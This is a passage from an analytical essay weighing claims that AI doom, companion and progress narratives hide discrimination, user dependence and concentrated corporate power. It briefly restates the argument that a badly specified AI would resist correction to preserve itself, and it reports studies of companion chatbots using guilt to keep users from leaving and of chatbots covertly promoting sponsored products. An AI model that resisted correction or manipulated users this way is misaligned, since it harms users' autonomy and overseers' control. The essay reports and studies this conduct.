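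This is decent support for the first premise, since a lone machine with a mind of its own, much like the one in the menace imaginary, appears in peer-reviewed journals as well as in films. The review isn't evidence for or against displacement, because Bareis and colleagues selected papers about existential risk, and such a sample cannot show whether work on discrimination became rarer. They write that spending resources on one future "inevitably" redirects them from another future or a present problem, but they assume this in their discussion rather than finding it in the papers.

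The review has other limits. Bareis and colleagues mostly write "many" or "a considerable proportion" instead of giving numbers. They acknowledge that the two databases leave out some scientific views, and they cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Weak papers about sentient machines also don't refute better ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard argument that a system with a badly specified goal would have a reason to preserve itself and resist correction, whatever the goal was and without needing to be conscious or hate anyone.

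For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars in the summer of 2020, in fields from computer science to literature, about which stories about AI dominated and which were missing. The interviewees mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They thought that popular stories tended to present AI as either a threat or a miracle cure, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from what AI could already do. One said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark, two prominent writers on existential risk, made the danger easy to talk about but did not prove that it was the greatest risk. Several noted that such films tend not to show the AI's designers and operators, which fits Ball's complaint about misplaced blame.

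Chubb and colleagues conclude that the dominant narratives "distract and mislead" the public. Their evidence is what experts believe about the public, and they acknowledge that they studied neither the stories in circulation nor the people who hear them. They also assumed in their questions that some stories dominated and others were missing. Some of the answers do not fit the crowding-out argument well. The interviewees expected surveillance and privacy to be prominent in people's minds, partly because of films about Facebook and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and some thought the public associated AI with lost jobs. If they were right, two everyday harms had not been crowded out. Much of what the interviewees found missing was good news, such as the modest help AI gives in factories, farms and postal sorting.

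### The claim that doom stories serve the industry

Many critics add that AI companies gain from stories about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues include this claim in their reconstruction of the distraction argument. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and draws politicians' bills in the same direction. But catastrophe stories could push discrimination out of the news whether or not AI companies profit from them, and evidence that companies profit would not show that anything had been pushed out.

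Calo gives two reasons why the industry might welcome stories of AI catastrophe. One is that "Doomsaying is great marketing." A business, school or government that hears AI could end the human race may conclude that the technology is powerful and worry most about being left behind. The other is that reducing bias, surveillance and job losses takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike paying for. He suspects that addressing extinction would call for white papers, workshops and some donations to computer science laboratories, which would cost far less. A disaster that hasn't happened also has no victims who can sue. Hanna and Bender saw the same pattern in the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. They called the commitments toothless and thought the wording hinted at apocalyptic threats at the expense of real ones.

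The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* makes nearly the opposite accusation, that fear of AI leads to regulation that suits the market leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested that the American government license those it trusted to train AI models, and licences would protect the leading companies from small competitors. *Nature*'s editors, by contrast, wrote that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The two accusations are compatible, because a company could want licences that keep rivals out and also want no liability for biased software. But a critic who makes both has to specify which rules doom stories make more likely, or any outcome will seem to confirm the theory. California's SB 1047 is already an awkward case for the claim about liability, because the bill was framed around catastrophe and would have made large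 AI companies legally liable.

Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment. Funding for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They add that the signatories of the extinction statement included academics, politicians and members of civil society with no obvious stake in AI sales. One of the team, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is hardly neutral, but that doesn't change the lack of evidence. The institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause, which would also be an odd way to promote the companies' products.

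Not all of the industry took up the story. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. That is close to the critics' position, and a large AI company may have found it just as useful. The fact that somebody profits from a message is weak evidence about why people believe it and no evidence that it is false. Makers of smoke alarms, for example, profit from warnings about fire, but that doesn't make the warnings false. Ball accepts this more readily than most. He thinks many of those who warn of extinction are sincere, and he cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe for the milder claim that the warnings may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not".

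### Tufekci's wrong nightmares

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci agrees that people are worrying about the wrong things, but she doesn't mainly blame images of killer robots. In the abstract of her December 2025 keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argued that both doom and optimism centre on the arrival of human-level or superhuman AI. She expects upheaval from less capable AI, which she calls "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", because societies rely on certain things being difficult. A good cover letter used to show that an applicant wanted the job, because nobody could write many of them, and a school essay showed that the pupil had done some thinking. AI makes such text easy to produce, which destroys both signals, and employers may then rely on something worse, such as the prestige of the applicant's university or their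 connections. Ingram, in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, relays these examples from a synopsis by the computer scientist Jessica Hullman.

Her evidence is historical. Many scholars expected the printing press to strengthen the Church, but Martin Luther used it to attack the Church. In a lecture in London in June 2026, she recalled that early commentators on the motor car discussed its speed and the welcome disappearance of horse manure, but not traffic jams, air pollution or climate change. According to Fulbright's report on the lecture, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026), the misplaced fear she had in mind by then was mainly mass unemployment.

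This complicates the case against the Terminator, because lost work is one of the everyday harms that the image is supposed to hide. Tufekci's examples also concern dangers that nobody had thought of, and people can overlook a danger without anything crowding it out. If newspapers in 1900 had printed less about manure, their readers would not have started worrying about traffic jams. Similarly, less talk of AI catastrophe may draw more attention to discrimination, which has advocates ready to use the time, than to a danger that few people can yet describe. Some specialists can describe it, however. Ingram cites Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic*, who reported that a man in the keynote audience told Tufekci that he and others already knew of such concerns. She replied that she mostly heard people in AI talk about unemployment or extinction.

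### A small chance of a very large loss

Price first replied to the *Nature* editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), written with the historian Matthew Connelly. His argument about how much attention a possible catastrophe deserves rests on a rule of risk management he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing one heart attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

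To show what can happen when it is broken, he uses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before the launch, engineers had warned that cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer one in 100. For AI, with eight billion lives at stake, Price suggests that the risk should be, as a very crude upper limit, no higher than that of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people would still mean an average of 800 deaths. Critics who call extinction "speculative" or "hypothetical" therefore haven't shown that attention to it is misplaced. They would have to show that the chance is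 almost nil, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to do that.

The rule could give power to anyone who can invent a big enough disaster, a problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price concedes this in general but thinks it irrelevant here, because the probabilities that leading AI researchers give are far from tiny. Ball would object that those numbers are worthless. He wrote that an Anthropic engineer's estimate of at least 10% within a decade seemed "plucked out of thin air", and Bareis and colleagues think that such figures make guesses look precise. They may well be right, but if the estimates are baseless, the probability is unknown, and that isn't enough to show that the risk is small enough to ignore. Price adds that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

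A better objection concerns urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the website of the machine-learning group fast.ai, argued that a global priority has to be pressing as well as important. It said that if the signatories of the extinction statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. Price's article gives a partial answer, taken from Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, that decisions made now about a technology can heavily constrain later decisions. A distant danger may therefore need early attention. How early depends on how fast AI is advancing, and the case for waiting is harder to make now than it was in 2023.

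The rule also does little to settle how much attention each risk should get. Two people can both accept it and still disagree about whether extinction should take up a tenth of a parliament's hearings on AI or half of them, because that depends on how much good another hearing would do. A danger can also deserve all the attention it gets and still draw that attention away from people the police have wrongly arrested. Price thinks regulators have to deal with near and distant risks together, and Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Calo agrees that society can attend to both in theory, but says that in practice concern for one takes attention away from the other. His only evidence is the word "priority" in the statement he was criticising.

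## The case that companion images conceal dependence and manipulation

Critics of the image of AI as a companion mainly argue that someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend or a servant will not examine it as a product with an owner. In *AI and Trust*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicts that people will think of AIs as "friends when they're really just services", and that the companies controlling them will exploit the mistake.

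In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) uses the title phrase for situations in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. The harms he lists are covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. All of them can happen while the software works as its owner intended, so someone watching for a rebellious machine would see nothing wrong. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* (2025) makes the concealment claim most directly, arguing that people who perceive a chatbot as a person will deal with that person and not with the data business behind it.

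In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) focus on apps sold for friendship, romance or emotional support. They adapt cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment that promises happiness but stands in its way. A lonely person turns to a companion app for relief, but the company earns more the longer that person stays, so it can profit from prolonging their loneliness. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox and describe three ways it hurts users: constant affirmation makes the app hard to leave, the company can rewrite the companion's personality at any time, and easy conversation with software replaces harder conversation with people. They don't think this happens to everyone, and they leave out children and general assistants such as ChatGPT.

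Affection for a chatbot is not a harm in itself. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Manzini and colleagues ask what makes a user's relationship with an assistant appropriate. They begin with values from good human relationships (benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care) but propose only minimum requirements, because users may reasonably disagree about what they want from an assistant. By that standard, a critic has to show that the relationship fails the user, not merely that it is odd.

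### From human-like cues to dependence

The argument starts from the observation that human-like cues invite trust. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a program that asked open-ended questions in reply to whatever people typed. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (Figueroa, 2026) retells the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew ELIZA was a program but asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, think today's chatbots provoke this response more strongly because fluent, fitting language used to come only from people. People may respond this way even when they know they are talking to a machine.

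On this account, trust then lowers scrutiny. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) describes a study in which participants rated flattering answers as more trustworthy than balanced ones and could not tell the two apart. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and the model replied that this seemed to come from a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Muldoon and Parke add a case where scrutiny would have been useful. The Mozilla Foundation reviewed 11 romantic chatbots and found that over 90% sold user data to third parties.

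The company also has a reason to keep the conversation going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, chat for a few turns and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the companion replied with guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or words that amounted to physically holding the user back. The exception was Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, which has a legal duty beyond profit. One exception is weak evidence about incentives, but it shows that a companion can let users leave. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, through curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

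A company's product can also become clingy without anyone scripting it that way. In *Tool or Companion?*, Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) point out that developers train models on human ratings, and that raters reward answers that seem warm and empathic. The model adapts to what the user likes, and the user comes to depend on it.

Dependence may not feel like an injury to the user. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) draws on users' own accounts, 63% of which mention distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory. Some users described a system reset as "profound grief". In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman complained to her companion that it no longer sent her gifts, flowers and poems. She raised this with the companion rather than the company, as one would with a partner who had grown cold.

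### How much dependence researchers have found

The best causal evidence comes from a British trial that Kirk, Davidson and colleagues report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions that ranged from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned 2,028 adults, representative of the UK population, to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

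People found the warmer versions more engaging at first, but by the twentieth session that advantage had shrunk by 62%, while attachment had grown. Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones raised sadness at parting by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the wish to seek AI companionship in future by nearly 6. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional matters, there was one more for every 11 people.

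These are modest effects in ordinary adults, and "dependency" here means a statistical profile, not a diagnosis. Over the month, the warm versions had no measurable effect, good or bad, on emotional or social health. But heavy users chat far more than participants did in a month of short weekday sessions, and attachment peaked at moderate warmth, not far above that of the typical model released in 2025.

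Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab suggest that serious dependence is concentrated in a small group. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Platform-wide averages would therefore hide the users most at risk, regardless of how people imagined chatbots.

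In the companion study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who chose to use it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. People who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it as a friend, were also more dependent. These results fit the critics' account, but people chose their own hours and formed their own opinions of the chatbot, so dependence may have produced the trust rather than the reverse. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

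One of its results counts against the first step of the argument. When time spent was held constant, people who talked to an expressive, emotionally engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed. Fang and colleagues conclude that more human-like design does not necessarily make things worse. I would put less weight on that than they do, because the engaging voice kept people talking for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, and holding time constant removes one of the main ways such a voice could do harm.

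Evidence on longer-term effects is more limited. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had stayed heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The links are very small (about 0.02 to 0.03 of a standard deviation). The study measured time with others and wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and talked to characters instead.

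In the British trial, participants who talked to a warm version of the AI rated it 14 points closer to a friend, on a scale from tool to friend, than those who talked to a cold version. The chatbot's own warmth changed how people saw it. Someone who had never heard of *Her* could become attached in the same way, and warm chatbots would still exist if society stopped picturing AI as a companion. Only experiments that change how a chatbot is described, while keeping the chatbot the same, can isolate the effect of the popular image.

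### Advertising inside a conversation

Companies can use a trusted adviser to advertise. According to Muldoon and Parke, the investment firm Ark Invest estimated that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use, and that advertising could raise this fivefold. OpenAI has announced advertising in ChatGPT. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) proposes "trained salesperson" as a better metaphor for chatbots than "assistant".

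*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well such a salesperson performs. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label lowered the figure only to 55.5%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

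Participants in Salvi and colleagues' experiment rarely identified the promoted books. Their average accuracy in naming them was 17.9% with the persuasive chatbot and 9.5% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent. This is strong evidence of hidden persuasion but poor evidence that a companion image hides it. Accuracy was even lower when the chatbot merely listed sponsored books first in neutral language (3.6%) and on a search page (2.9%), which has no companion image. The chatbot was also presented as a shopping assistant. People who follow Maurich Novelli and colleagues' advice to treat conversational AI primarily as a tool may therefore escape some emotional dependence but still be persuaded to buy sponsored books.

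### What regulators noticed, and when

If the companion imaginary concealed these dangers, officials should have been slow to see them. The dates give that idea only partial support.

The companion app Replika had users around the world before ChatGPT existed, and demand for such apps surged during the Covid-19 pandemic. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. At about the same time, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, and some users were so distraught that moderators of a Reddit forum posted suicide prevention information. In late March, journalists reported that a Belgian man had killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot.

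On 22 October 2024, Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit in Florida against Character.AI's maker over her teenage son's suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into intense exchanges and encouraged self-harm. More families sued, and in autumn 2025 the company announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The parties in the Garcia case reported a settlement in principle on 7 January 2026, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

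American regulators and legislators acted within a year of Garcia's complaint. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. In October California's governor signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise believe it human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, to take a break. A New York law with similar duties, which also cover adults, took effect in November.

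Italy's order came before the Belgian death was public, so at least one regulator saw the danger early despite the friendly image. In America more than two years passed between the first reported death and SB 243, but that is not long for legislation. Demanuele and Arai, in *AI companions*, draw a comparison with social media, where safeguards came only after the harms were widespread. Few people thought of Facebook as a friend in its own right, yet governments took longer to act on it. Novelty, lobbying and the ordinary pace of lawmaking can evidently delay regulation even without a companion image.

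The image may even have helped people notice the danger sooner. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, users immediately compared its flirtatious voice to the one in *Her*. The consumer group Public Citizen urged the company to suspend the voice mode because of the risks to vulnerable users, according to the group's own report, *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026). *Her* is about a man who becomes dependent on a product, so anyone who takes the comparison seriously already has that danger in mind.

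The critics have a better case about which dangers officials acted on. Lawsuits, the federal inquiry and much of the legislation centred on minors and suicide. Yet a third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They mostly used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and seldom used dedicated companion apps. Figueroa argues that even laws written for companion chatbots overlook advertising within conversations. He wants to ban undisclosed promotion in emotional exchanges, though he concedes that each individual loss will look trivial.

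That concession suggests a simpler explanation than the imaginary. When a child dies, the parents can sue and testify, but a man who bought the wrong e-book doesn't know that he lost anything, and a woman who spends her evenings with a chatbot may not think she has lost anything either. The history of SB 243 suggests the same explanation. An early version would have required operators to prevent reward features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. They had noticed the danger well enough to describe it in a bill, and chose not to act on it.

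### What users gain and what they know

Defenders of companion apps reply that the benefits are real. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a study in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom said without being asked that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can check what those 30 would have done without the app, or whether the people whose deaths critics attribute to chatbots would otherwise have lived. The same review describes a 21-day randomised trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. This suggests that daily use does not automatically lead to dependence, at least over a few weeks. Claypool accepts that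 some users benefit but warns that loneliness is also a signal to seek company, and that an app that soothes the feeling may worsen the isolation.

Defenders can also say that users are not fooled. The average participant in the British trial still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend, although the warm versions shifted that view. Only a minority of the ChatGPT users whom Phang and colleagues surveyed considered it a friend. In De Freitas and colleagues' final experiment, people recognised the manipulation in the app's farewells and became more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described limits on dialogue, which the paper regards as a way to make money from the relationship.

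This is a good objection to the word "conceal", but the danger remains. Weizenbaum's secretary knew what ELIZA was. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, while confiding personal troubles to an AI, remarked how sad it was to be venting to an AI because they had no one else. If knowing that a chatbot is not human protects people so poorly, a notice saying so, which SB 243 requires in some cases, will do little for an adult who already knows it.

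In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. Users who had become attached to GPT-4o protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers. These users knew that a company owned their companion, and they petitioned OpenAI to let them keep it.

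## The case that progress narratives conceal concentrated power

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o and bring it back because it owned the model. Critics of progress narratives worry about a few companies having the same kind of power on a much larger scale, deciding how AI affects jobs, schools and armies. They think stories of unstoppable progress discourage people from asking whether anyone should have that power.

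The argument in these stories is that AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that if one country or company holds back, another will get there first. On this view, the only decision left is whether to lead or fall behind, and anyone who still asks whether to build AI, who should own it or who should decide how to use it seems to have missed the point.

"AI" can mean many things. It may well be inevitable that somebody will build very capable systems, since many people know how to and many more want them. But that doesn't make it inevitable that the systems will arrive by a certain year, that six companies will own them or that the police will use them. Speakers who have made only the general claim plausible often talk as if they had also settled when the systems will arrive, who will own them and how they will be used.

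### Inevitability in national strategies

Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, traced this argument through the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany from 2016 to 2020. Political leaders presented AI either as a complete break with the past or as the next in a line of national triumphs. Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser in the first Trump administration, did the latter when he listed machine learning directly after American oil and medicine. Both versions make technology look like a force that acts by itself, to which people can only adapt.

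The strategies then turned to competition. The US Department of Defense warned in 2019 that failure to adopt AI would weaken alliances, reduce access to markets and lower the standard of living. A German strategy warned that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Finally, leaders offered themselves as guides. President Macron told a French audience in 2018 that the revolution was happening today, not in 50 or 60 years, and that France had to make choices.

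Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this last step doesn't fit the others, because a force of history leaves little room for leadership. In practice, the strategies assumed that a country would adopt AI and left open how it would do so. Bareis and Katzenbach quote Julia Powles's complaint that the goal is always to fix AI systems, never to use a different system or none.

Some of this uniformity comes from the choice of documents. Bareis and Katzenbach read only papers that governments had labelled as AI strategies, and a government that wanted no AI would be unlikely to publish one. They also relied on close reading and did not count how often each theme appeared. They say that such rhetoric can leave questions about power unmentioned, but they quote Macron's warning of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a means of control. None of their quotations from him concerns the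 power of companies, however. Official documents also cannot show how citizens respond to them, but researchers have tested responses to positive messages about AI in experiments.

### Three manifestos

Governments are not alone in presenting the future of AI as fixed. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared one text from each of three rival camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superhuman AI would probably wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen speaks for "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Alex Hanna works, concentrates on present harms. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared the texts on four dimensions:

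| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless governments halt or strictly control development | Abundance through unending growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI laboratories don't take the danger seriously enough | Entrepreneurs lead, and markets reward merit | Communities share decisions, and power is spread more evenly |
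| Role of science and technology | AI takes over discovery from people | More technology solves every material problem | Technology is political, and some of it should stay unbuilt |
| Determinism or human agency | A short time remains to create a global "off switch" | Only free markets lead to prosperity | AI deepens inequality unless people resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future as settled unless people adopt the camp's remedy, and that this narrows the policies governments consider. But they define determinism too broadly. A doctor who says an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics is not a fatalist. MIRI asks for a halt and DAIR defends the right not to build, so two of the three texts promote options that the progress imaginary supposedly hides.

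Andreessen's manifesto fits the inevitability argument better, but he also has to attack the alternatives. In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, he dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and associates their views with Frankenstein and the Terminator. Here the menace imaginary helps the progress imaginary, because people can avoid answering a worry about inequality by passing it off as a fear of killer robots.

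Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic ideas in national policy. Brazil's strategies present AI as a precondition for progress, Russia's as a way to avoid depending on Western platforms, and a 2025 American executive order as a contest for global leadership. They say they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. Policymakers in different countries may use similar language because they have read the same manifestos or because their countries all have rivals.

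### Trump's speech on "super intelligence"

On 22 September 2026 President Trump gave the UN General Assembly a short version of the argument. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) relays a Fox News report that he said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and claimed a large lead over China. "Super intelligence" was his new name for AI, because "artificial" made it sound fake. He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology and said he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. Stan found no official transcript, and news outlets' versions differ in places, so the gist is more certain than the wording.

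Trump was answering people who wanted to slow AI development. Several American industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown because they feared self-improving AI and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) names Sam Altman and Dario Amodei among the executives who wanted more regulation and "pacing".

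This is a problem for the strong version of the filtering effect. Barkett, who thinks the progress imaginary makes alternatives look "anachronistic", relied on essays by the same two men. Two years after those essays, both men were asking for a slower pace, and the American president was arguing against it to the world's governments. Their request did not threaten their own position, though, because a company can develop AI more slowly, under more rules, and still own it.

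Trump, like Andreessen, ridiculed the warnings. According to *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (The New Indian Express, 2026), he compared people who say that "robots are going to attack us" to people who warned about global warming. This comparison doesn't address the call for regulation of Big Tech that Brazil's President Lula had made earlier in the debate.

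### Who holds the power

The fullest statement of the claim about concentrated power is *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. It traces the problem to about 2012, when it became clear that existing methods worked much better with more data and computing power. The large technology companies already had both, and they hired the people who knew how to use them. The report counts six key developers as of 2025: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI depended on Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's. Other companies could enter the market, but they needed the large companies' computers to build their products and their platforms to reach customers. When the US government sought to make Google sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it, which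 the report takes as a sign of that dependence.

In their account, the idea that artificial general intelligence is inevitable protects this arrangement. If one company doesn't build it, another will, so governments have an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. The race with China makes the leading companies look like national assets and helps persuade public agencies to grant tax exemptions, worth billions of dollars in total, for data centres that local people may not want. It can also make a proposal to break up a company look like help for China.

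Brennan and colleagues also object to asking whether ChatGPT is useful when the more important question is whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. The same objection applies to some work on everyday harms, since a researcher could test many hiring programs for bias without asking who owns them. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) extends the criticism to the menace imaginary, arguing that the idea of a "human versus machine" contest obscures the companies and governments that decide what AI is for.

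Campaigners wrote *Artificial Power*, and its low estimate of AI's abilities is now badly out of date. But Brennan and colleagues say their argument holds whether or not the technology works, and better technology strengthens it, because six companies with very capable machines have more power than six with unreliable ones.

It is harder to show that the concentration itself does damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who predicts that concentrated influence will lead to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment to explain how it becomes harmful and why existing ways of correcting it fail. Brennan and colleagues answer with more than a decade of cases in which people could not contest an automated decision about a job, a loan or a criminal charge. These cases show that banks, employers and courts have misused software, often against people with little power, but they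 are weaker evidence about the companies that build the largest models.

### Four options said to disappear

Critics say that talk of inevitability removes four options from debate: refusing to build or use AI, delaying it, putting it under public ownership, and using competition law against the companies that control it. If they are right, these options should be hard to find in politics, but only some of them are.

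Proposals to delay AI are easy to find. Besides the executives' call for a slowdown, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures shortly before Trump's speech, though neither the United States nor China signed, according to The New Indian Express. American senators had considered a pause much earlier. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, most of them from the technology industry. Industry witnesses called AI unavoidable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal considered a pause but rejected it as not feasible.

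The inevitability story may have helped persuade him, but so may the choice of witnesses. Senators who hear mainly from companies are likely to absorb the companies' views even without a shared imaginary, and Leach acknowledges that lobbying and research funding matter too. Six hearings also can't represent all of Congress, whose framing of AI Schiff has studied separately.

Competition law hasn't disappeared either, and much of the evidence is in *Artificial Power* itself. Brennan and colleagues report that the Justice Department had proved that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, and was seeking remedies that had been "all but inconceivable" a few years earlier. They add that the power of big technology platforms had become a central question in American politics. But the Google cases concerned search and advertising, and Brennan and colleagues fear that companies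 will use AI as cover to escape similar treatment in the AI market.

Refusal has advocates at DAIR and AI Now but hardly appears in the official strategies. An older case, which Leach retells from the political theorist Langdon Winner, shows how this can happen. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester in the 1950s, and an estimated 32,000 jobs in the industry later disappeared. An organisation representing farmworkers sued university officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. Many people dismissed the machine's opponents as "antitechnology". The opponents could see the harm, but the idea of progress gave others a reason not to take it seriously. If something similar happens with AI, progress narratives would reduce the weight people give a danger without stopping them from seeing it.

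Public ownership is the example that best fits the critics' claim. In an interview by Nova (2019), *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, Katzenbach said he missed visions of AI "as a public good". In March 2020, a US national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did propose that the government fund a national infrastructure for AI research. Leach relays Meredith Whittaker's criticism of the plan, and thinks such schemes steer public money towards research that suits the industry while presenting this as "democratizing" access. Still, proposals for public ownership may be scarce simply because many governments were unwilling to pay for large-scale AI, the cost of which Brennan and colleagues call "eye-watering".

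### When competition really does leave no choice

The best reply to the critics is that competition between countries can be a real constraint. Suppose two countries can each race or slow down, and score the results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If both slow down, each gets 3, because the technology is safer. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so a minister who says "if we stop, they won't" is describing the situation accurately. Both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 3.

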